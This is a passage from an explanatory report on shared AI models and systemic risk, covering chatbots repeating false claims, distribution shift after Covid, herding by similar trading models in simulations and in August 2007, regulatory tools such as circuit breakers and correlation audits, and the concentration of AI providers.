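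A false page can have the same effect as a missing one. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that a BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts, which OpenAI's and Google's products soon repeated as true. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tested ten AI tools on false claims in the news and found that they repeated 35 percent of them in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, attributes the rise to live search. Over the same year, though, the share of questions the tools declined fell from 31 percent to zero. Among answered questions, the share of repeated falsehoods rose from 26 to 35 percent, so nearly half of the overall increase came from answering more often.

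More recent results are better. In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods and failed less often than ordinary search engines. But reliable sources are scarce in the first hours of a crisis, and Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools do worse where such sources are scarce.

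Soon after a world event, many people have heard the same rumor and build it into their questions. Suzgun and colleagues gave four chatbots questions with one false detail, such as a statistic attributed to the wrong organization. Accuracy fell from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. The test used only 100 questions per model, all in English, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

Search also doesn't help products that never use it. An assistant that processes insurance claims from a file is unlikely to check whether the law changed last month unless its developers planned for that.

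### Whether older methods would have done better

The Covid evidence is mixed. About two-thirds of the banks in the Bank of England's survey did not report worse model performance. In the sepsis study, all 24 hospitals ran the same model. The share of patients flagged generally jumped at larger hospitals, but results varied a good deal among smaller ones.

Simpler methods were affected too. Bholat and colleagues say that banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones. Before hospitals had sepsis models, many used a checklist of temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count, and a feverish, breathless Covid patient would often have met its criteria too. Distribution shift comes from relying on the past, which rules written by a committee do as much as models.

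People learned from the same past as the models, but they can notice that something new is happening. Michigan's nurses knew why their wards had changed, while a model that scores patients with a fixed formula cannot detect the reason. Replacing people with models is therefore more dangerous after a shock than in ordinary times, when the models may well make fewer mistakes than people.

### Responding to a trigger that nobody controls

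Staged rollouts don't protect against an event like a pandemic, which affects every deployment at once. Rolling back the model doesn't help either, because the earlier version was trained on even older data. A second model from another developer gives little protection if its training also ended before the event.

Some events spread in stages, which can give places hit later a warning that a military raid would not. Covid filled hospitals in northern Italy weeks before it reached Michigan, so an American hospital could in principle have asked how software in Italian hospitals had been affected.

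The first defense is monitoring, most obviously of the model's accuracy. But checking accuracy requires people to work out the right answer for a sample of new cases, as *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes, and a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. The alternative is to watch for changes in the model's inputs. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reports that tools for this worked in simulations with retinal photographs, and recommends testing them on real past shifts before relying on them. These tools show that something has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the model is now wrong, since a rise in sepsis alerts, for example, may just mean that more patients have sepsis.

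Sharing a model helps most with retraining, though only for some tasks. A developer needs around 100 true cases to estimate, within about 8 percentage points, the share of cases an alert catches. If 1 patient in 100 has the condition, a hospital that admits 400 patients a week needs 25 weeks to collect them, while 24 such hospitals together need about one. Pooling data saves much less time with loans. If a loan counts as a default after three months of missed payments, the first example takes at least three months to appear, however many banks share their data.

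The delay is even longer for language models. Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge dropped off in December 2024, and Anthropic released the model in May 2025. Until a newer model is available, a provider can mention a major event in the system prompts of its own products, but each business that built on the model has to update its own prompts.

When a model becomes wrong everywhere at once, its users need a fallback. The University of Michigan could switch off its sepsis alerts because its nurses and doctors still knew how to look for sepsis themselves. A hospital that had come to depend on the alerts, and no longer had the staff to work without them, would have had to leave them on. In Britain, the government guaranteed 100 percent of its Bounce Back Loans to businesses, and banks bypassed their credit models by lending without assessing whether borrowers were creditworthy. The public bore the risk.

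## Shared models and herding in financial markets

In 2020 banks' models went wrong because economic conditions changed. Models used in financial markets can also change conditions themselves, because their trades move the prices they use as inputs. Economists call it herding when many market participants trade the same way at the same time. They worried about herding long before AI, and they have studied its connection with shared models more closely than researchers in other fields have.

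### How a fall feeds itself

Suppose several hundred funds use similar models to read the news and decide what to trade. A company reports slightly disappointing sales. Most of the models slightly lower their estimates of what its shares are worth, and the funds sell within minutes. Because so many funds sell at once, the price falls further than the news justifies.

The lower price then leads to more selling, because some models treat a falling price as a reason to sell and some funds have rules that make them cut their holdings after a loss. The price falls again, and journalists write about the fall, which gives the models more bad news to read.

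How far this goes depends on how much further selling each fall causes. If every 1 percent fall leads to sales that lower the price by another *g* percent, the total fall is the initial one multiplied by

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

Suppose that *g* would be 0.8 if all traders used these models, and that trades made without them cancel out. Then *g* is 0.8 times the models' share of trading.

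| Share of trading by similar models | Further fall after each 1 percent fall | Total fall that starts with 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.2 percent | 1.25 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.4 percent | 1.7 percent |
| 75 percent | 0.6 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 100 percent | 0.8 percent | 5 percent |

The last quarter of the market to adopt the models does more damage than the first three quarters together.

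Similar models can also reduce a fall in price. If their output indicates that the price has fallen too far, they buy, and *g* is negative. At *g* = −0.8, a 1 percent fall shrinks to about 0.56 percent. Similarity therefore strengthens the combined effect of the models' trades, and the danger depends on whether they buy or sell when prices fall.

### The funds of August 2007

Investors can herd without language models or even shared software. In the week of August 6, 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost large amounts, although the stock market rose on two of their three worst days. These funds bought shares their models rated highly and sold short an equal value of shares their models rated poorly, meaning they sold borrowed shares and hoped to buy them back for less. A general rise or fall in the market should therefore have made little difference to them.

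Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT couldn't see the funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short the ones that did best. In 2006 the simulated strategy earned an average of 0.15 percent a day, with a standard deviation of 0.52 percent.

| Date in August 2007 | Return of the simulated strategy |
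|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16 percent |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83 percent |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86 percent |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92 percent |

The strategy's returns on Wednesday and Thursday were each more than five standard deviations below the 2006 average. The strategy had become less profitable over the years as more money pursued the same opportunities, and funds had borrowed more to make up the difference, which made such losses far worse. A fund with four dollars of shares bought and four dollars sold short for each dollar of its own capital would have lost about a quarter of that capital in three days.

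Khandani and Lo suggested that one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Selling its shares pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had sold short pushed those prices up. Other funds held similar portfolios, so they lost money too. Those that had borrowed heavily also had to reduce their positions, which moved prices further in the same directions. Prices snapped back on Friday, which helped only the funds that had kept their positions. The evidence for this hypothesis was indirect, but the hypothesis explains both the losses and the sudden recovery.

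The funds had mostly built their models separately, but the models became alike because they learned from the same price history and published research. The models may have been right about the shares, but too many funds held the same positions, and no fund could have discovered that by testing its own model on past data. Similarly, an employer testing the hypothetical hiring model that rejects people who took time off to care for a relative could not discover that other employers were rejecting the same people.

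### Whether better models trade more alike

Ross, So and colleagues, including Lo, tested seven language models on 64 invented trading scenarios in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). The scenarios differed in the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

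If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, two models that both buy are simply both right. The researchers therefore estimated how much each model usually bought or sold for a given gap between value and price, and subtracted that amount from its trades. If a model usually buys 10 shares at a $20 gap and buys 12 in one scenario, the extra 2 come from something else, such as the trend or the analysts. The researchers used these differences to test whether different models departed from their usual behavior in the same scenarios.

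The seven models' unexplained trading was similar, and more so in pairs with higher average ability. This was true whether ability was measured by MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test that Bradley examined, or by Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. MMLU-Pro scores accounted for 58 percent of the variation among the 21 pairs, and Arena scores for about 48 percent. Whether the two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues found much the same for multiple-choice questions on HELM.

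Ross and colleagues also estimated how much variety would help. The variance of a single model's unexplained trading was 0.021, and averaging across any number of such models can't bring it below 0.010, because the models share part of it. This implies an average correlation of a little under 0.5 between models, so averaging many of them reduces variance only about as much as averaging two independent models. Kohli also found an equivalent of about two independent models, using nine models that judged text.

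The evidence that ability causes the similarity is weaker than the statistics make it look. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data, and a test that treats the pairs as separate observations will understate the uncertainty. The paper lists ability scores for eight models, most of them small and inexpensive, such as GPT-5 nano and a version of Llama with three billion weights. The two measures of ability also rank GPT-5.4 nano very differently, second from the bottom of the eight on MMLU-Pro but third from the top on Chatbot Arena.

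A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean more risk, because the floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance, and better models may vary less. Suppose weak models have a variance of 0.040 and a correlation of 0.25, while strong models have a variance of 0.0125 and a correlation of 0.8. The floor is 0.010 for both groups, and the strong models are more correlated only because they have less independent noise. Ross and colleagues recognize that ability can move correlation and variance in opposite directions, but they estimate one floor for all the models together, so their estimate can't show whether the floor rises with ability.

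### A simulated market, with and without misleading news

The next experiment simulated a market for one share. Some traders were copies of one language model and the rest traded at random. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and dropped to $90 after another third. The traders saw a somewhat inaccurate estimate of that value, and the price rose or fell with the balance of their buy and sell orders.

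For all three language models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When language models did all the trading, the size of the remaining pricing error depended on how strongly each model responded to a mispriced share.

| Model | Shares ordered per dollar of mispricing | Average distance of the price from the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
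| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

Sonnet 4.6 was the most capable of the three models on both general measures, but it kept the price least accurate because it traded most cautiously. In this favorable version of the feedback loop, every trader pushes the price back toward the right level.

The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every trader read in every round. When the commentary was mixed and general, the models still did better than random traders, and every order they placed was in the right direction. When all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the price became less accurate as the number of language models increased. When language models did all the trading, the average error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

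When the true value rises to $120 and the price is still near $100, a trader who believes that $120 is 25 percent too high will value the share at $96 and sell when it should buy. Every other trader has read the same commentary and sells too. Haiku placed only 54 percent of its orders in the right direction, Gemini 68 percent, and Sonnet 42 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The experiment may make the models look more gullible than they are. The commentary told them to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment tested whether they follow a false instruction as much as whether they judge news well. It also didn't compare them with people, and a human trader who heard the same thing from eight analysts might well have sold. The researchers ran each version of this experiment only three times, and the earlier one five times. All the language models in a run were copies of one model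 with the same starting cash and shares, so they tended to run out of one or the other together. Ross and colleagues think this was the main source of shared behavior across different models in their simulation, and real funds don't start out identical.

The paper concludes that using more providers wouldn't deal with the main cause of correlated trading. The 21 pairs give some support for this, but no experiment tested a market with a mixture of models. Using different models probably wouldn't have helped much in the second experiment, since they would all have read the same eight comments, but a trader with another source of information would have helped.

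### Whether AI agents follow the crowd

Herding can also mean that people ignore what they know and copy others. Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested language models for this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They repeated laboratory experiments that other researchers had run with people, in which traders act in turn and can see what earlier traders did.

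In the simplest version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. When the first trader buys, the price rises to 70, because the purchase suggests that the hint was good. If the second trader gets a bad hint, the two hints cancel, so the asset is worth 50 on average and the trader should sell at 70. If the second hint is also good, the asset is worth about 84 on average and the trader should buy. The price already includes what the earlier trades revealed, so each trader does best to act on the private hint rather than copy the others.

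In Hansen and Lee's trading experiments, language models made rational decisions more often than people do, relying mainly on their private information instead of the market trend. They conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles of the kind that spread when investors copy one another. However, explicit instructions to maximize profit could lead the models to follow the crowd when that was the best choice, and other variations of the experiments showed that the models had picked up some human biases.

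Hansen and Lee's result seems to conflict with that of Ross and colleagues, but the experiments differ in what the traders know. Hansen and Lee gave every trader a separate hint, so traders that each followed their own hint would make different trades. In the misleading version of Ross and colleagues' market, every trader read the same thing. A model that sticks to its own information helps prevent herding if other traders don't have the same information. A thousand copies that each rely on the same news feed will all trade the same way without paying any attention to one another. Ross and colleagues' experiment therefore seems closer to the danger of a shared model, although it is also the more artificial of the two.

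### Runs on a fund

The European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a third kind of experiment. Four economists, writing in their own names, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. If the fund's investments are very weak, it will fail whatever investors do, and if they are very strong, it can repay everyone at once. In between, the fund survives if investors stay and fails if they all leave, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others will do, as in a bank run.

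Some of the simulated investors used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions repeatedly and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. These investors all withdrew, even when the fund was strong enough that nobody needed to. The economists attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too.

For example, suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 four times in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.2. A program that averages its old estimate with its latest result will cut its estimate for staying from 1.2 to 0.6 after a single failure, and then withdraw. Withdrawing gives it no new information about staying, so the estimate remains at 0.6 unless the program happens to try staying again. A thousand such programs can all settle on the worse choice without communicating.

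Language models never withdrew when the fund was strong. When it was neither strong nor weak, copies of the same model with the same instructions made different choices, and their written reasoning showed that they had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. In such cases, economic theory allows for either everybody staying or everybody leaving, and the instructions favored neither.

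The economists regard this unpredictability as a risk of its own, and it would certainly make withdrawals hard to plan for. It may also be a little safer, since a fund is more likely to survive losing half its investors than all of them. When the economists gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' beliefs became more similar and they acted together. The information gave each model a reason to choose, and because it was roughly right in every case, it mostly favored the same choice.

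So the language models disagreed when they had no information and agreed once they had some. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a headline that a fund is in trouble could lead many of them to withdraw at once. The Q-learning result may matter more now because, according to the ECB study, machine-learning algorithms already account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. But the simulated programs used a simple version of the method, and firms test their real trading systems, set limits on them and can switch them off.

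### What the authorities have measured

Central banks have warned about herding by AI for years. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, wrote for the ECB that widespread use of AI could increase herding and make markets move together more. Since then, authorities have learned much more about how many firms use AI but little about whether those firms' systems behave alike.

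Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote the main European assessment, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Their data on banks came from spring 2023, and they warned that it was probably out of date. Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) cites a survey by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and a regulator's remark that things have changed significantly since. In November 2026 the ECB published a special feature on the subject, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. Its figure for AI use in Europe covers businesses of every kind, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Christine Lagarde, who heads both the ECB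 and the ESRB, gave more specific numbers in a speech, *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026), which The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports.

| Period | Group | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 85 EU banks | Most neither used AI nor planned to soon, and very few used language models | Cecchetti and colleagues |
| November 2024 | British wholesale financial firms | About 75 percent used AI, mainly for internal work, security and fraud detection | Eurofi |
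| 2025 | EU businesses of all kinds | About 20 percent used AI, up 6.5 points in a year | EconoTimes |
| 2026 | Significant euro area banks | Nearly 90 percent used generative AI | The Brussels Times |
| 2026 | Asset managers | 5 percent gave AI full or partial authority over investment recommendations or trades | The Brussels Times |

The last two rows matter most here. The 90 percent includes banks that only use a language model to summarize contracts, which adds nothing to herding. The 5 percent pose more of a herding risk, but that figure is a share of firms, and those firms could manage much more or much less than 5 percent of the money. Authority over recommendations also doesn't imply authority to trade. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and that this could change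 quickly (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*).

People can also herd by following a model's advice. If portfolio managers at forty firms ask similar models what a central bank's statement means and get similar answers, they may all trade the same way, and a survey of autonomous systems would miss it. This may be the more common case, since Cecchetti and colleagues report that asset managers use AI mainly to support decisions that people make. They also report that the few funds that advertise their use of AI have done no better or worse than others. That is reassuring about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't show whether the funds hold the same shares.

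None of these figures measures how similarly the firms' systems would trade, so that part of the assessment is a judgment about what could happen. Cecchetti and colleagues list eleven existing features of AI that could increase risk to the whole financial system, and rank the similarity of models third, after the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers. The ranking is based on how many kinds of financial risk each feature could affect, and explicitly not on how serious the effect would be. They also point out that the problem is older than AI, because everyone in finance learns from the same textbooks and four suppliers have more than half the market for risk-management software.

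Past experience with fast automated trading is a little more reassuring than the simulations. According to Ross and colleagues, American shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, and recovered within the day. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that such crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices recovered quickly and few firms suffered. They worry that AI could bring the same speed to slower parts of the financial system.

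### Many firms stopping at once

The authorities also fear that an outage, a cyberattack or a faulty repair could stop many firms at the same time. The chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, raised this risk in a letter in August 2026. Breeden had argued in June that authorities should treat such an event as more likely than before, and cited CrowdStrike's 2024 update as a repair that itself caused the disruption. In the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić links the same risk to firms' reliance on a few outside suppliers.

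The fear of a shared outage has firmer support than the fear of herding, because one faulty file has already disabled millions of machines, many of them at banks and other large firms. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's special feature found that firms could share a risk even if they used AI for different tasks. A bank that screens payments with a model and an asset manager that uses the same model for research won't trade alike, but both tasks stop if the provider's service fails.

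The two dangers can also combine. If a popular model goes down during a sharp market fall, the funds that use it to find bargains may stop buying while others keep selling. No authority has published an estimate of how likely that is.

### Stress tests

An ordinary stress test checks whether one bank could survive a recession or a market crash. It usually takes the crash as given, so it can't show whether the banks' own reactions would make the crash worse. Cecchetti and colleagues add that the usual tests trace losses through the loans banks make to each other, so they miss cases where many firms fail together because of one flawed model.

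The Bank of England has run an exercise in which firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn how others responded, and then decide again. This reproduces the feedback loop with real participants, and Breeden wants to run more of these exercises. In a project called Logos, the Bank, the German central bank and the BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, are experimenting with simulated AI agents to find out which features of an agent's design could lead to herding.

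If supervisors can identify those features, they could ask firms to avoid them. The three experiments suggest checking whether the agents read the same sources, whether they learn by trial and error, and what they are told about profit. But the answers will depend on the models in use at the time, and firms replace their models often. By the time a central bank finishes a year-long simulation, few funds may still use the models it tested.

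### Trading halts

Supervisors can already interrupt the feedback loop directly with circuit breakers, which stop trading when a price moves too far. On American stock exchanges, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. Circuit breakers work whether people or models are selling. During a halt, the price can't keep falling and prompting more sales, and people have time to check whether the news is true.

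A trading halt is less useful if the models read the same false commentary when trading resumes. Fifteen minutes is also a short time for a firm to work out why its model is selling. Cecchetti and colleagues want authorities to consider broader and more frequent halts, probably with the help of AI. They acknowledge difficulties, including more volatile trading as prices approach the limit and trading that moves to other countries to avoid the limit.

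A market-wide circuit breaker wouldn't have halted trading during the week in August 2007 when the funds lost a quarter of their capital, because the broad market fell only about 3 percent on its worst day. Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial markets, raises a similar concern in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) about private markets and others where buyers and sellers deal directly with one another. He describes a downside scenario in which fast automated trading spreads there, and says that halts may work less well in such fragmented markets than on exchanges.

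Breeden has asked whether markets need a stronger version, a switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. To use it, someone would have to decide within minutes that the models were at fault.

### Borrowing and cash

Regulators can also weaken the loop by limiting how much participants borrow, which makes the similarity of their models less dangerous without reducing it. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, a fund with eight dollars of positions per dollar of capital lost about a quarter of its capital. With two dollars of positions, it would have lost about 7 percent and would probably not have had to sell.

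This is a good reason to take seriously Cecchetti and colleagues' conclusion that existing rules are probably sufficient if authorities adjust them for AI's speed and scale. They suggest changes to the capital and cash that banks must hold, and ask central banks to consider whether they could lend quickly enough in a fast crisis. They caution that their conclusion assumes AI develops roughly as it had up to the autumn of 2025. The rules are also most developed for banks, and the EU was still working on a comparable framework for funds and other non-banks.

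Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are much less optimistic about intervening during a crisis. Lee, who also worked on the herding experiment, and Sriram Nagaraj of the Cleveland Fed prove that when many AI agents share a model, they also share a risk that adding more agents can't dilute. If the harm is irreversible and the agent's action can't be intercepted in time, monitoring doesn't reduce the chance of it. They recommend limiting in advance how much the system depends on any one model. The numbers in their paper are illustrations, and the proof holds only under its assumptions. It seems to apply better to a payment that can't be recalled than to a fall in prices, which often reverses, although a recovery doesn't help a fund that has already gone bankrupt.

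### Audits of correlation

Ross and colleagues propose that regulators measure how alike models behave across the whole population, as well as testing each model separately. A supervisor could use a method similar to theirs, sending the same scenarios to many firms' systems and comparing the trades. A single firm couldn't do this because it would need its competitors' responses.

Such an audit would need more scenarios than their experiment. With 64 scenarios, a measured correlation of 0.48 between two systems could reflect a true value from about 0.3 to 0.7. With 1,000 scenarios, the range narrows to roughly 0.43 to 0.53. The supervisor would also need to test firms' complete systems, including their instructions, data and trading limits, because two funds with the same model may use it very differently.

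The choice of scenarios would matter even more. In the simulated market with mixed commentary, all three models traded in the right direction every time, so an audit limited to that scenario would have found little to worry about. The same models failed together when the commentary was misleading. A useful audit would therefore include false news, sudden shocks and missing data, though it would still miss triggers that nobody had anticipated.

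Supervisors could also collect basic facts they lack, such as which models firms use for trading and how much money depends on each one. According to EconoTimes, the ECB's special feature calls for better data on AI use. Of these tools, only circuit breakers, borrowing limits and older stress tests are in regular use, and authorities designed them for falling markets in general. Simulations of AI agents are still experimental, and correlation audits are only a proposal.

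## Why deployment concentrates on a few providers and what diversity costs

A supervisor who wanted to know how similar firms' trading systems are would first have to find out which models the firms use. Companies that process payments or measure web traffic publish some figures on which providers businesses in general use, and in most of these figures a few providers are far ahead of the rest.

### How concentrated the market is

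Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, can see which AI companies its American business customers pay. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), 43.8 percent of them paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8 percent paid OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) cautions that Ramp's customers tend to adopt technology early, and that the payment data leave out employees who use free chatbots.

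Web traffic includes free users but misses software that calls a model directly. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026) reports estimates from the measurement company Similarweb. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion in August, out of roughly $175 to $200 billion for the industry.

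| What the figure counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses on Ramp that pay each company | August 2026 | Anthropic 43.8 percent, OpenAI 39.8 percent |
| Visits to chatbot websites | Spring 2026 | ChatGPT 53.7 percent, Google's Gemini 26.7 percent, Claude nearly 8 percent |
| Revenue of the generative AI industry | Summer 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI together, somewhat over half |

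The revenue figure is rough, partly because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. Surveys by investors are even less useful. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40 percent and OpenAI's at 27 percent. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the investment firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share at about 56 percent. Each firm found the company it had invested in ahead, though the two counted different things (Menlo left out chatbot subscriptions).

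Chatbot web traffic has become less concentrated. In a year, the effective number of providers rose from about 1.6 to 2.7, mostly because Gemini grew. This is the number of equal-sized providers that would make the market equally concentrated, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each provider's share of visits.

### What draws customers to the same providers

The cost of training favors the companies that already have the most customers. Suppose a leading model costs $500 million to train, within the range that Bengio and colleagues give, and is replaced after a year. That cost is a little over 1 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, which You and Bye put at more than $40 billion. Every other company that mainly develops models, a group that excludes Google, had less than $1 billion in annual revenue when last reported, and would have to spend more than half of it to train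 the same model.

Providers also commit to computing capacity years ahead. In its November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is nearly 14 times its reported annualized revenue at the end of July. A company with commitments that large needs many customers, so it has good reason to cut prices and sell its models wherever it can.

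Newcomers can still get some computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI investment at nearly $1 trillion a year and estimates that most of the resulting computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Shortages can also hurt the leader. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) lists limited capacity among the threats to Anthropic's position.

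Differences in quality move customers quickly. In early December 2025, OpenAI was getting about 60 percent of what first-time business buyers spent with OpenAI and Anthropic. By March 2026, Anthropic was receiving more than 73 percent of all spending by first-time buyers, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026), which also uses Ramp's data. This followed Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5, which You and Bye associate with a sudden improvement in coding agents.

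Many buyers don't need the best model, but they often buy a cheaper one from the same company. Providers charge by the token, which is a word fragment. Ramp reports that the leading models accounted for 45 percent of the tokens its customers bought, down from a peak of 53 percent in August. Much of the growth was in cheaper models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series.

Bundling matters most for Google and Microsoft, which include AI in office software that businesses already have. Ramp found that only about 4.5 percent of businesses paid Google for AI, but its *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) describes this as an undercount, because many businesses get Gemini as part of Google Workspace. Okta (2026), which sells sign-in software, found in records from more than 20,000 organizations that Anthropic had fewer than half as many business accounts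 as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. Sign-in records can't show whether someone who opened Microsoft 365 used its AI, so this comparison measures how many people Microsoft can easily reach.

Switching costs are low for subscriptions, so they do little to explain why deployment concentrates on a few providers. According to Ramp, 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI company. Ramp economist Ara Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) that about 4 percent of customers cancel each month at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At that rate, nearly 40 percent would leave within a year.

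Switching providers is harder for a company that has built a product around a model, because it has to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests. Even where switching is easy, customers may not spread across providers. They can leave a provider after a failure, but they can also all move to the new leader within months.

### Two employers and one ranking

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show how two buyers can each have a good reason to choose the same system and both end up worse off. In their model, two employers each fill one job from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants itself or use a vendor's more accurate ranking, which is the same for both employers. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining applicant on its list.

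Suppose two employers are choosing among many applicants, one of whom is outstanding and the rest ordinary. Each employer's own ranking puts her first half the time, and the employers' mistakes are independent. A vendor's ranking puts her first 60 percent of the time and second 12 percent of the time.

| Employer A uses | Employer B uses | A hires her | B hires her | Either hires her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
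| Its own ranking | Its own ranking | 37.5 percent | 37.5 percent | 75 percent |
| The vendor's | Its own ranking | 45 percent | 35 percent | 80 percent |
| The vendor's | The vendor's | 36 percent | 36 percent | 72 percent |

If two employers both use their own rankings, the one that hires first has a 50 percent chance of getting the best candidate. The second gets her only if the first missed her and its own ranking put her first, which happens 25 percent of the time, so the average chance is 37.5 percent. If both use the vendor's ranking, the first has a 60 percent chance and the second only 12 percent, for an average of 36 percent. The second employer's chance is so low because it can get her only when the ranking they share has wrongly put someone else first.

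Employer A does better with the vendor's ranking whatever B does. Switching from its own ranking raises its chance from 37.5 to 45 percent if B uses its own, and from 35 to 36 percent if B uses the vendor's. The same is true of B, so both adopt the vendor's ranking and end up at 36 percent, below the 37.5 percent each had when both used their own.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove for a broad class of rankings that there is always some shared ranking, more accurate than the employers' own, that both will adopt to their joint loss, however accurate their own rankings are. The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. The employer that hires second must also do better when the one ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. The loss doesn't depend on an outage,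 an attack or any other unexpected event. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer.

The paradox depends on the vendor's advantage being modest. If the vendor's ranking put the outstanding applicant first 70 percent of the time instead of 60, each employer would hire her 41 percent of the time, and both would gain. A company replacing its own old software with a far better language model would probably gain in the same way. The paradox seems more relevant to a choice between two good models, one slightly better than the other.

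The example also shows why buyers rarely choose variety, because the employer that adds it does worse while its competitor benefits. If both employers use the vendor's ranking and A goes back to its own, the chance that someone hires the outstanding applicant rises from 72 to 80 percent. But A's own chance of hiring that applicant falls from 36 to 35 percent, while B's rises from 36 to 45.

If 1,000 deployments share every failure and one moves to another model, the worst day has 999 failures instead of 1,000. If the other model fails slightly more often, the company that moved has made its own service worse for a tiny improvement in everyone else's safety. But it can also keep working, and perhaps win customers, on a day when its competitors can't. That gives companies a reason to buy protection against outages, which everybody notices, and much less reason to pay for a model that makes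 different mistakes.

### Second suppliers and open models

Many businesses already pay two providers. Among businesses on Ramp in January 2026, 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and 16 percent of all businesses paid both, up from 8 percent a year earlier. By April, 52 percent of the businesses that paid either company paid both, which works out to about 23 percent of all businesses. Okta found that most of its customers use more than one AI platform, though it sells software for managing multiple platforms.

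Paying two providers does not by itself give a company a fallback. Kharazian describes companies where the engineers prefer one model and the sales team another. If the engineers' model stops working, the sales team's subscription helps only if the engineers can get accounts and their tools work with the other model. These businesses also don't generally have one model check the other.

Falling prices make it cheaper to maintain a real fallback and to send every request to a second model for checking. Ramp's index of what businesses pay fell 41 percent, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in late summer. But the price cuts came partly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves customers less reason to try other providers.

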